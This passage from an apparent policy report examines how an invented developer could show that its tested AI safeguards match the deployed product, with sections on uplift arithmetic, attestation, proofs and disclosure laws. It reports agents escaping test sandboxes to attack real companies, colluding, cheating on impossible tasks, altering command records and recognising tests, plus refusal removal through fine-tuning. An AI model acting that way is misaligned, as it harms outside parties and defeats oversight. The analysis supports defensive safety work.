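where *a* is the number of people who attempt an attack each year, *D* is the expected damage if one succeeds, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on it, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates R for a world with the safeguarded model and for one without any model, and the difference is the uplift.

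In the formula, safeguards increase the time an attacker needs to get a given number of requests fulfilled, but they don't change the attacker's chance of success once that number is reached. The red team's effort curves show how much time safeguards add. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also recommends replacing pass and fail counts with estimates that combine likelihood and severity.

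Suppose ten people a year try an attack that takes 90 requests. Each can use the answers to three requests a day, and anyone who gets all 90 answers then has a 2 percent chance of success. The table gives invented figures for how long the attack takes and how many of the ten would persist that long.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 300 | 2% | 0.004 |
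| Model without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 0.1 |
| Filter that an attacker must defeat separately for each request | 210 | 5% | 0.01 |
| Filter with a universal jailbreak that takes 20 days to find | 50 | 40% | 0.08 |

Without safeguards, the model adds 0.096 successful attacks a year, or about one a decade. With a filter that forces attackers to start over for each request, it adds 0.006, or about one every 170 years. If Fernhill's limit were 0.01, the filter would pass. With a universal jailbreak, the model adds 0.076, so most of the filter's protection is lost.

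The figures for persistence matter as much as the test does. If 10 percent of attackers, instead of 5, would carry on for 210 days, attacks rise by 0.016 a year even with the filter, and the filter fails. A red team can measure how long it takes to defeat a filter but not how patient terrorists are. Clymer and colleagues rely on experts for that figure, and for the number of attempts, the damage, and the judgement that the test requests resemble real ones. They call the parameters highly uncertain and accept that some of the model's assumptions are false, but they argue that a developer can choose cautious values for all the parameters.

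The example assumes that the model affects risk only by saving time. This is doubtful because a helpful chatbot might also persuade more people to try, which would raise *a*. The example also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful because one published jailbreak would help every attacker at once. Simulating a sudden jailbreak partly addresses the second problem, but nothing in the example addresses the first.

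The example also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues defended this assumption partly by arguing that models seemed unable to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive testing. That argument is weaker now. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts, internal readings suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

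The figures don't show whether awareness of being tested makes a model look safer or more dangerous, which is Cheema's main complaint. In one study, OpenAI found that models which reasoned a lot about what a test required respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what most people would expect. Clymer and colleagues also argue that a model is unlikely to have a hidden aim that would lead it to refuse a bioterrorist in a test and help one later. This other half of their defence still seems sound for misuse, but it would be much weaker in an argument about what a model might do on its own initiative.

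Fernhill can't yet justify its claimed rate of 1 in 1,000. Its test with 30 biologists supports a rate of about 1.1 percent by the rougher calculation. At that rate, an attacker whom Fernhill permanently bans after ten conversations still has about a 10 percent chance of getting a complete answer. Fernhill could hire 300 testers, or it could claim a higher rate and use the uplift model to show that this rate is tolerable.

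The Institute advises developers to let third parties criticise the justification and to consider publishing a redacted version. Fernhill would have good reason to redact the successful attacks and the details of the filter, but not its estimate of how long attackers persist. Publishing that estimate would help nobody defeat the filter, and whether the filter passes can depend on it.

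## Showing that the tested system is the system in use

Suppose Fernhill hires 300 testers, and they report a good result for version 4.2 of the model with version 7 of the filter. The hospital that buys access to the model sees only a product name and a text box, so it can't tell which version is answering or whether the filter is on. The result is evidence about the hospital's risk only if the hospital is using the system the testers attacked, and if the test environment worked as the testers thought. In 2026, four of the largest AI developers disclosed cases in which a test environment had worked differently than the testers thought.

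### How a product can differ from the tested system

Sometimes a developer tests one version of a model and releases another. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a high score on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. An experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released, earned that score and ranked second. The released version later ranked about 32nd. Meta's announcement used the word "experimental", but most readers would have assumed that the score belonged to the released model.

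Testers also switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. The result then describes the bare model, which can behave very differently from the product. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into computer infrastructure during a security exercise. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt (its standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects it to its tools). The bare model's rate would greatly overstate the risk to someone using ChatGPT, but OpenAI staff run the same model without those protections, so the ChatGPT rate would understate the risk inside the company.

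Settings can change by accident. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's answers worse, although the models had not changed. In the worst hour, 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different purpose. Users complained, but Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected the problem.

Another route into the model, such as the service for large customers mentioned earlier, may bypass the filter. That service might also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Qi and colleagues (2023) removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Fernhill's filter could still block a fine-tuned model's harmful answers, but only if Fernhill runs the filter on that route.

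### The test environments of 2026

When testers switch off a model's safeguards, people outside depend on the test environment's isolation for protection, so the isolation is itself a safeguard. The environment's operators claim that nothing inside it can reach anything outside except what they have allowed, and this claim needs evidence as much as Fernhill's claim about its filter does.

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off the classifiers that block such work in its products. OpenAI (2026) at first described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access limited to an internal service for installing software. The company later said it had "tested and validated" the environment. But the models found previously unknown flaws in the internal service, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production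 systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for help with the test.

Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

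OpenAI's staff had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent with internet access it should not have had. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over the internal service. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. Hugging Face noticed the later attack, stopped it on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its tests on 20 July, when an investigation into a separate alert found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

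One missing check was a monitor that reads the models' reasoning. OpenAI ran such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident. An extra alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run, and nobody stopped it on 27 June.

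Nobody had made sure that the tasks were possible, either. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the right answers without exploiting the target software, and METR's understanding is that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted them. The isolation failure threatened the test's results as well as Hugging Face, because an agent could have scored well on a task it had not done.

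The other developers' cases required no unknown flaw. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, had built exercises in which a model attacks a fictional company to retrieve a hidden text. The models had internet access, although their instructions stated that they did not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the connection was open. Anthropic began the review only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic could initially reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

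According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, staff normally look up a fictional company's name to make sure that no real company uses it, but in this case they missed a little-known website. Anthropic lists the checks that were missing, such as testing every path to the internet before the run and monitoring the run live. It had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six bad ones. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment would have taken seconds and revealed the open connection before any model used it.

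Even the large review covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, an assumption it had not tested. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found more runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also withdrew part of its first explanation, given in July, that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The mismatch between the instructions and the environment had made the models' behaviour much harder to interpret.

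Other customers of Irregular had the same problem:

- OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July that its models had also reached the internet in these tests and exploited a real website, according to OpenAI (2026).
- Meta said on 5 August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let one of its models onto the internet, where it hacked another company, CTV News reported.
- Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a weblog on AI.

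The fault behind the disclosures probably affected more than one test scenario. Irregular traces the disclosures to a single scenario, but Anthropic reports that each of the first three incidents came from a different one. Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run. It also says that customers typically want results from thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for checking.

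The AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It told them which networks to attack and named some systems as off limits, but did not specify how they could use the open internet. OpenAI reports that the Institute found 19 events in which models went out of bounds, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The Institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour.

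A routine connection test would have caught Irregular's fault but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI's environment was set up as intended and still had flaws. Someone as capable as the agents has to attack the environment to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration itself. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model under test try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access. Testers are also asked to confirm that each task is solvable and to monitor every run live.

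### Records and hashes

Even if Fernhill's test environment worked as intended, Fernhill still has to show the hospital that the system it tested is the one it sells. The table lists five ways to do this, from the simplest to the most demanding.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the hospital must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration record | Versions, settings and network access for each run | A dated log entry | Whoever writes and keeps the log |
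| Published hash | The model, filter or test set | A short string that identifies the file | That Fernhill tested and now runs that file |
| Repeat test on the live service | Questions sent through ordinary accounts | A comparison with the original result | That Fernhill can't recognise the testers |
| Hardware attestation | Model, filter, test set and test program | A score and a signed statement of what ran | The chip maker and anyone with access to the machine |
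| Zero-knowledge proof | Model, question and answer | A proof that anyone can check | The mathematics and the software that implements it |

A commentary in SC Media, a publication for security professionals, proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run. The record would include the version of the test environment, the network access in effect, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, and a reference to the stored evidence. An evaluator that discovers a fault three months later could tell each customer whether it affected their runs. The commentary also proposes that contracts require this notice when the fault is discovered during someone else's test.

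Keeping these records mostly takes some engineering and storage, and working without them can take far more effort. Anthropic had Claude read 9.2 million transcripts to find out which runs had accessed the internet. If the company had recorded the network access each run actually had, it could have looked up the affected runs. The record has to contain measured access, because an entry copied from Irregular's instructions would have read "no internet".

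The agents under test must also be unable to alter the record. METR found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had made part of the record show a different command from the one they ran. The changes were small, and METR could still reconstruct most of what happened. But an evaluator who relied on such a transcript alone could be wrong about what the model did.

Fernhill writes its own records, so it could change an entry after a bad result. Publishing a hash makes some of these changes detectable. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string (64 characters in the common version, SHA-256). Changing a single number in the model produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. Fernhill can publish its model's hash without revealing anything useful about the model. If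 it later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash to confirm that the file is the same.

Hashing a model is quick. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a computer that processes one gigabyte a second would hash it in a little over two minutes. Fernhill can also publish a hash of its test questions before the test, so that it can't quietly drop the hard ones afterwards. If a file is short enough for others to guess, Fernhill should add random characters before hashing it and reveal them later. Otherwise, an outsider could check guesses against the published hash.

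A hash identifies the exact contents of a file, but it doesn't show how Fernhill uses that file. Fernhill could publish the hash of version 4.2, test that version and sell another. It could also publish hashes for ten versions and later mention only the one that passed. A public register of every version and every test run would expose this selective reporting, but detecting a swapped version requires evidence from the live service.

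### Repeat tests on the live service

An outside laboratory can buy ordinary accounts and repeat part of the test without telling Fernhill. This costs little more than subscriptions and staff time, and it tests what customers actually get, including the effects of serving bugs and forgotten settings. But attacks are a slow way to detect a different system. If version 7 lets through 1 percent of a set of harmful requests and its replacement lets through 2 percent, the laboratory would need to send about 2,300 requests to each version to have a good chance of noticing the difference.

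Comparing ordinary answers is quicker. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers to the same prompts from a model's published weights and from commercial services that claimed to offer that model. They then used a statistical test to check whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of about 77 percent across a range of alterations. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's released weights.

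A difference of this kind can have an innocent cause. Some services compress a model to save money, and the compressed version may be just as safe, but tests of the original don't measure its safety.

Fernhill doesn't publish its weights, so the laboratory would have to save a set of answers during the main test for later comparison. For the filter, it could save the decisions on several hundred borderline questions, such as detailed but legitimate ones about vaccines. Retraining the filter would probably change many of these decisions, and the questions would do no harm if they got through.

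The hospital must also trust that Fernhill treats the laboratory's accounts like any others. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made this public in 2015. A developer could similarly apply stricter safeguards to accounts it knows belong to testers. The laboratory can reduce this risk by using accounts in other people's names and mixing its test questions with everyday ones. It still can't test a version that Fernhill uses only internally.

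### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a chip produces the evidence. Some chips can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When a program starts, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with the key. Anyone can then check the signature with the manufacturer's public information and compare the hash with the expected program's hash. The checker also sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs along with the hash, so that Fernhill can't reuse an old signature.

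*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety testing when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. At Fernhill it would work as follows:

1. Fernhill and an outside laboratory agree on a test program, and both read its code.
2. Fernhill loads the encrypted model and filter, and the laboratory loads its encrypted questions. Neither can see the other's files.
3. The protected program runs the test and releases only the score, along with a signed statement that identifies the program, model, filter and questions by their hashes.
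4. When the hospital connects to Fernhill's service, its software asks for another signed statement and checks that the model and filter have the same hashes as those in the test.

The fourth step shows that the product is the system that was tested. Without it, the hospital would know only that some model had passed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise say that when countries check each other's models, the code and weights must be the same in the evaluation as in deployment. Apple already offers customers a version of this check in its Private Cloud Compute service. Apple publishes records of the software the servers run, and an iPhone will send a request only to a server that attests to running software in those records.

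*Attestable Audits* demonstrated the method with a prototype that ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. The slowdown on modern chips appears to be small. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) tested models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and found that protected mode reduced speed by less than 7 percent on typical queries, and by almost nothing on the largest model. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data on its way to and from the graphics processor, and a large model spends relatively more of its time computing. This explanation is plausible, although some of the researchers work for Phala, a company that sells protected computing. For Fernhill, rebuilding its live service so that every server can produce these statements would be a bigger burden than the slowdown.

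The hospital also has to trust the chip maker, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. It must also trust whoever has physical access to the machine, which is harder in a safety audit than in most uses of the technology because the party with a reason to cheat may own the building. A bank that rents a protected server from a cloud company, by contrast, mainly worries about hackers and dishonest staff. In 2024, *BadRAM* showed that about $10 of equipment could defeat the protections on AMD server chips, and AMD issued a fix. In 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that equipment costing under $1,000 could extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD systems. An attacker could use those keys to forge attestations, including for protected computing on Nvidia's processors. Intel and AMD replied that their designs are not meant to stop physical attacks.

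Scher and Thiergart likewise doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced government, but they suggest that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often make up for weak technology. Fernhill could run the audit on machines in the laboratory's building, or let inspectors seal and film its own machines. The hospital would probably accept a signature from a chip in a sealed rack, since forging it would take a deliberate crime by several people. A signature from an unwatched machine in Fernhill's basement deserves less confidence.

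### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Fernhill would first publish the hash of its model, or a similar commitment. It could then prove that the committed model produces a given answer to a given question, without disclosing the model. A proof of a false claim would pass the check only with negligible probability. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed packaging such proofs into a certificate that a model with fixed, secret weights achieved a stated score on a public test.

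The obstacle is that proving a computation takes far more work than doing it. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved a complete run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, whereas the run itself takes seconds at most. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took seconds to check. Fernhill's model is probably many times larger, and the work of proving a run grows with model size, so the following figures are optimistic.

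If Fernhill made 3,000 test attempts of 50 messages each, and each message required a 15-minute proof, the proofs would take 37,500 hours of computing. A hundred processors could finish them in about 16 days, which is expensive but possible for a test that Fernhill runs twice a year. Proving even one message from each of 10 million daily conversations would require more than 100,000 processors running continuously.

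Fernhill could instead prove only a random sample of its answers. It would sign every answer, and an outsider would later choose which ones it must prove. If 1 percent of answers came from a different model, 300 randomly chosen proofs would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one and would take about 75 hours of computing. Customers would have to keep their signed answers so that Fernhill couldn't leave out ones it didn't want checked. Some would also have to agree to let an outsider see their conversations.

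The proof covers only the computation that Fernhill puts into it. If Fernhill includes the model but not the filter, the hospital can't tell from the proof whether the filter was on. Current proof systems work with whole numbers, so they prove the behaviour of a slightly rounded version of the model. Fernhill would have to sell that rounded version, or show that the rounding makes no difference to safety.

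Neither attestation nor a proof can show that the test was good. Scher and Thiergart separate three difficulties in checking an evaluation: that it covers the right model, that the process is secure for both parties, and that the evaluation is effective. The cryptography and the secure chips address only the first two. A flawless proof that Fernhill's filter blocked 990 of its biologists' 1,000 requests would not fix the gaps in that test.

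The same applies to isolation. OpenAI's test environment might well have passed an attestation in early July, because the flaws were in the intended software, and a chip would have confirmed only that this software was running. At Irregular, an attestation that included the network settings could have exposed the fault if someone had compared those settings with what the models were told in their instructions.

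### Which changes end a result's validity

Fernhill's claim expires as soon as the company changes the model or the filter. Hashes make this rule easy to enforce, since any change produces a new string, but they also make it very strict. Correcting a spelling mistake in a file changes the string as much as replacing the whole model. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its filters every 24 hours, so under this rule its test results would be valid for only a day. It could keep them valid longer by stopping the retraining, but its customers would then be less well protected.

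An update can change behaviour a good deal. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same sensitive questions to two OpenAI models in March and June 2023. GPT-4 became more cautious, answering 21 percent of them in March and 5 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 became less cautious, going from 2 percent to 8 percent. The product names stayed the same, and a customer could not have predicted June's results from March's.

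A workable rule would set out in advance how much testing each kind of change requires. Fernhill might adopt the following:

- **A retrained filter.** Fernhill automatically reruns every attack that has ever worked, together with the borderline harmless questions, before it puts the new filter into use. The result from the human testers carries over for at most three months.
- **A new or further trained model.** The old result lapses, and the human testers start again.
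- **A new route to the model,** such as a fine-tuning service. No existing result covers it until someone has tested the filter there.
- **A new server type or system prompt.** Fernhill compares a saved set of answers with fresh ones, and repeats the attacks if they differ.

The three-month allowance is the weakest part. Rerunning old attacks shows that the new filter still stops them, but retraining may have opened a gap that none of them would find. Fernhill could allow for this by claiming a higher attack success rate between full tests than immediately after one. It could also have a few skilled testers attack each new filter for a day, which would catch the worst regressions for a small fraction of what 300 people cost.

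A test environment can also become unsafe without anyone changing it. Irregular points out that someone may register a web address that matches a fictional company in an old exercise, so its staff need to recheck the names before each run. OpenAI drew a similar lesson about its own network, where several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. It now wants AI agents to attack its isolation continuously, which would show how well the isolation works currently rather than when engineers approved it.

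The hospital needs a much simpler version of this. Fernhill could keep a public page that lists, for each route into the model, the version and filter in use, their hashes, the date and result of the last full test, and any changes since. An outside laboratory could check the page against the live service every month. If the hospital connects through a cloud company and the page doesn't list that route, the hospital should ask Fernhill for a test before relying on the filter.

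## What disclosure laws require developers to show

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, would require Fernhill to publish a safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state about certain incidents. It would not require the company to keep a page like the one described above. New York and the European Union have laws with similar duties. The hospital can read only what these laws make public, unless it has negotiated for more in its contract.

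### The case for disclosure

Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate AI early, but waiting may leave the public exposed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and twelve co-authors, defends SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies can check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the evidence to write later rules. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

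In Cisco's tests, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was one of the weaker models against single harmful prompts but resisted attacks in conversations best. An early California rule requiring models to resist a fixed share of single harmful prompts would have made it look like a weak model overall. If developers publish how they test, a regulator can compare their methods and later require the best one.

The Carnegie paper calls SB 53 a first step, and says that California must also strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. One contributor has since moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. These moves are relevant, but the paper's argument depends on whether SB 53 brings out evidence good enough to base later rules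 on, and so on how lawmakers worded each duty.

### Four kinds of statement

Disclosure laws can require a developer to state that it has a policy, that it ran tests, what the results were, or that its safeguards work. The table sorts the main duties into these four types. The EU column combines the AI Act with the code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act.

| What the developer has to state | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | EU AI Act and code of practice | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) |
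|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a policy | Public framework | Public framework | Framework sent to the EU's AI Office | Public safety protocol, with redactions |
| It ran tests | Public summary, including how far third parties were involved | Much as in SB 53 | Documented adversarial testing, with outside evaluators in many cases | Test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests |
| What the results were | Public summary | Much as in SB 53 | Model report sent to the AI Office | Kept on file, with a yearly statement of compliance to the state |
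| Its safeguards work | No such duty | No such duty | Written reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable | Yearly outside audit of compliance, including a duty of reasonable care |

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The listed causes include expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. Fernhill's reply that the answer was in any textbook could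 therefore be a legal defence.

If Fernhill is large enough, its framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the mitigations it applies, and the use of third parties to assess how well those mitigations work. This requirement is easy to meet, since even "We consult outside experts where we judge it useful" describes an approach.

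Fernhill must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Much of the report is product information, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. It must also summarise Fernhill's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and other steps the company took under its framework. Fernhill could write that its filter blocked 99 percent of 1,000 harmful requests and that an outside firm took part. The law doesn't require Fernhill to disclose how often its engineers ran the test, what the outside firm concluded, or why 99 percent was enough.

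A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but Fernhill's own framework describes how the company decides which changes are substantial. The filter is a separate model, so if Fernhill retrained it in March and it got worse, the company could argue that the main model had not changed and leave January's figure in place.

Some of the most useful information goes only to the state. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models used internally, normally every three months. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so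 the hospital could not tell from it whether any incident involved Fernhill.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk comes closest to testing effectiveness. If Fernhill announced that its filter "reliably prevents" help with weapons, and its own tests showed otherwise, the state could sue. Reporting the best of six test runs as if it were the only one might also be misleading. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and it covers only claims that a developer chooses to make.

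Employees who assess or manage these risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it. An engineer who knew about the other five runs could make such a report. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and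 report every year, but none of these provisions requires a developer to show that a safeguard works.

The EU requires more under Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents. They must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, so a provider that accurately described a large risk but did nothing to reduce it would break the law.

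The Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice sets out how to do this. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory generally has to send the AI Office a model report that justifies releasing it. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margin the company has allowed, and what conditions would invalidate the reasoning. The code also calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks. Fernhill could probably use much of its safety case in such a report, including the claim about 1 in 1,000 attempts.

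Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception may matter in biology, where few people can both attack a filter and grade an answer about pathogens.

However, the code lets Fernhill set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office sees far more than the public does. Signatories only have to publish a summary of the model report if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The hospital might therefore learn less about Fernhill's tests from the EU report than from the California one, even though the EU's reporting requirements are more demanding.

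Since August 2026 the European Commission, which the AI Office is part of, has also had the power to test models itself. Article 92 lets it do so to judge compliance when the information a company has supplied isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

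No other power in the table's three enacted laws lets a government check Fernhill's number by attacking the filter itself. The Commission would need weeks of work from skilled attackers, and would face the same problems of overcounted attempts and unpublished attacks as any other tester. Even so, a developer that knows the Commission may repeat its test has a stronger reason to report the result accurately than one whose regulator can only read the summary.

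### What SB 1047 would have required

The version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, from 2026, to check whether they complied with the bill's safety requirements. People often describe the bill as having outsiders decide whether a model was safe, and Seth and Sankarapu write that it would have imposed "third-party safety determinations", which SB 53 then dropped. The final text of SB 1047 contains no such determination. Early drafts included a "positive safety determination", but the developer would have made it.

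Those requirements went further than SB 53's. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An auditor checking compliance would therefore have had some reason to ask whether Fernhill's filter worked. But the bill mainly told auditors to assess the steps a developer had taken and its internal controls, so an auditor could have met the requirement by reading documents, without attacking any safeguards. SB 53 has no duty of care. Its opening findings mention "due care" only as something collective safety will partly depend on.

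SB 1047 also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. For outsiders, losing this requirement may have mattered more than losing the audit. With Fernhill's prompts, grading rules and settings, a competent laboratory could have rerun the test and found out whether 99 percent was typical or the best of six runs.

Seth and Sankarapu also say, incorrectly, that SB 53 dropped SB 1047's civil penalties. SB 1047's penalties were much larger, at up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training on a first violation, but they mostly applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's penalties are small, but the state can seek them even when nobody has been hurt. SB 53 did drop the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, which critics had called technically infeasible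 and a barrier to open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Why vague plans are safer for developers

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. This makes its voluntary promises legally binding, but also gives the developer a reason to promise less.

Fernhill could promise in its framework not to sell any model until the filter has blocked at least 98 percent of 1,000 new harmful requests. Or it could write that it "will evaluate safeguards as appropriate and may delay a release". Skipping the test to match a rival's launch would break the first promise but not the second. The public would face the same risk either way, but Fernhill could be penalized only if it had made the precise promise.

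If Fernhill's framework made 20 precise promises, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being broken in a given year, Fernhill would break one a year on average and have a 64 percent chance of breaking at least one in any given year. If its lawyers made 15 of the promises too vague to break, that chance would fall to 23 percent without any change to the model or its filter. A firm in Coglianese and Lazer's model faces the same perverse incentive, because it may prefer not to plan if it expects to be punished for what its plan uncovers.

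The financial incentive is modest because the fines are small. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the duty to apply, takes in an average of about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum fine for one violation. If officials found that Fernhill had broken its own safety plan, the bad publicity would probably cost it more than the fine. But customers and researchers may also think less of a company whose plan commits it to nothing.

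The rule on revisions also gives developers leeway. If Fernhill materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, the rule would let Fernhill drop the 98 percent test, release the model the next day, and explain the change four weeks later. Fernhill's transparency report would still be due on release day and could not be misleading about compliance, so a court might take a stricter view. Requiring developers to publish changes before they take effect would remove the doubt.

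### How much the plans commit companies to

Many of these plans were vague before SB 53 made them binding. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on each of 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Each score comes with the passage that supports it, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

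A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so unsolved science is unlikely to be the only reason for the low scores. The gap between the combined best practices and the median score was widest in governance, at 75 percent versus 20. The median score for naming an executive responsible for risk, which requires no scientific breakthrough, was zero. In risk analysis, the combined best practices reached only 39 percent, which is consistent with some of the methods not existing yet.

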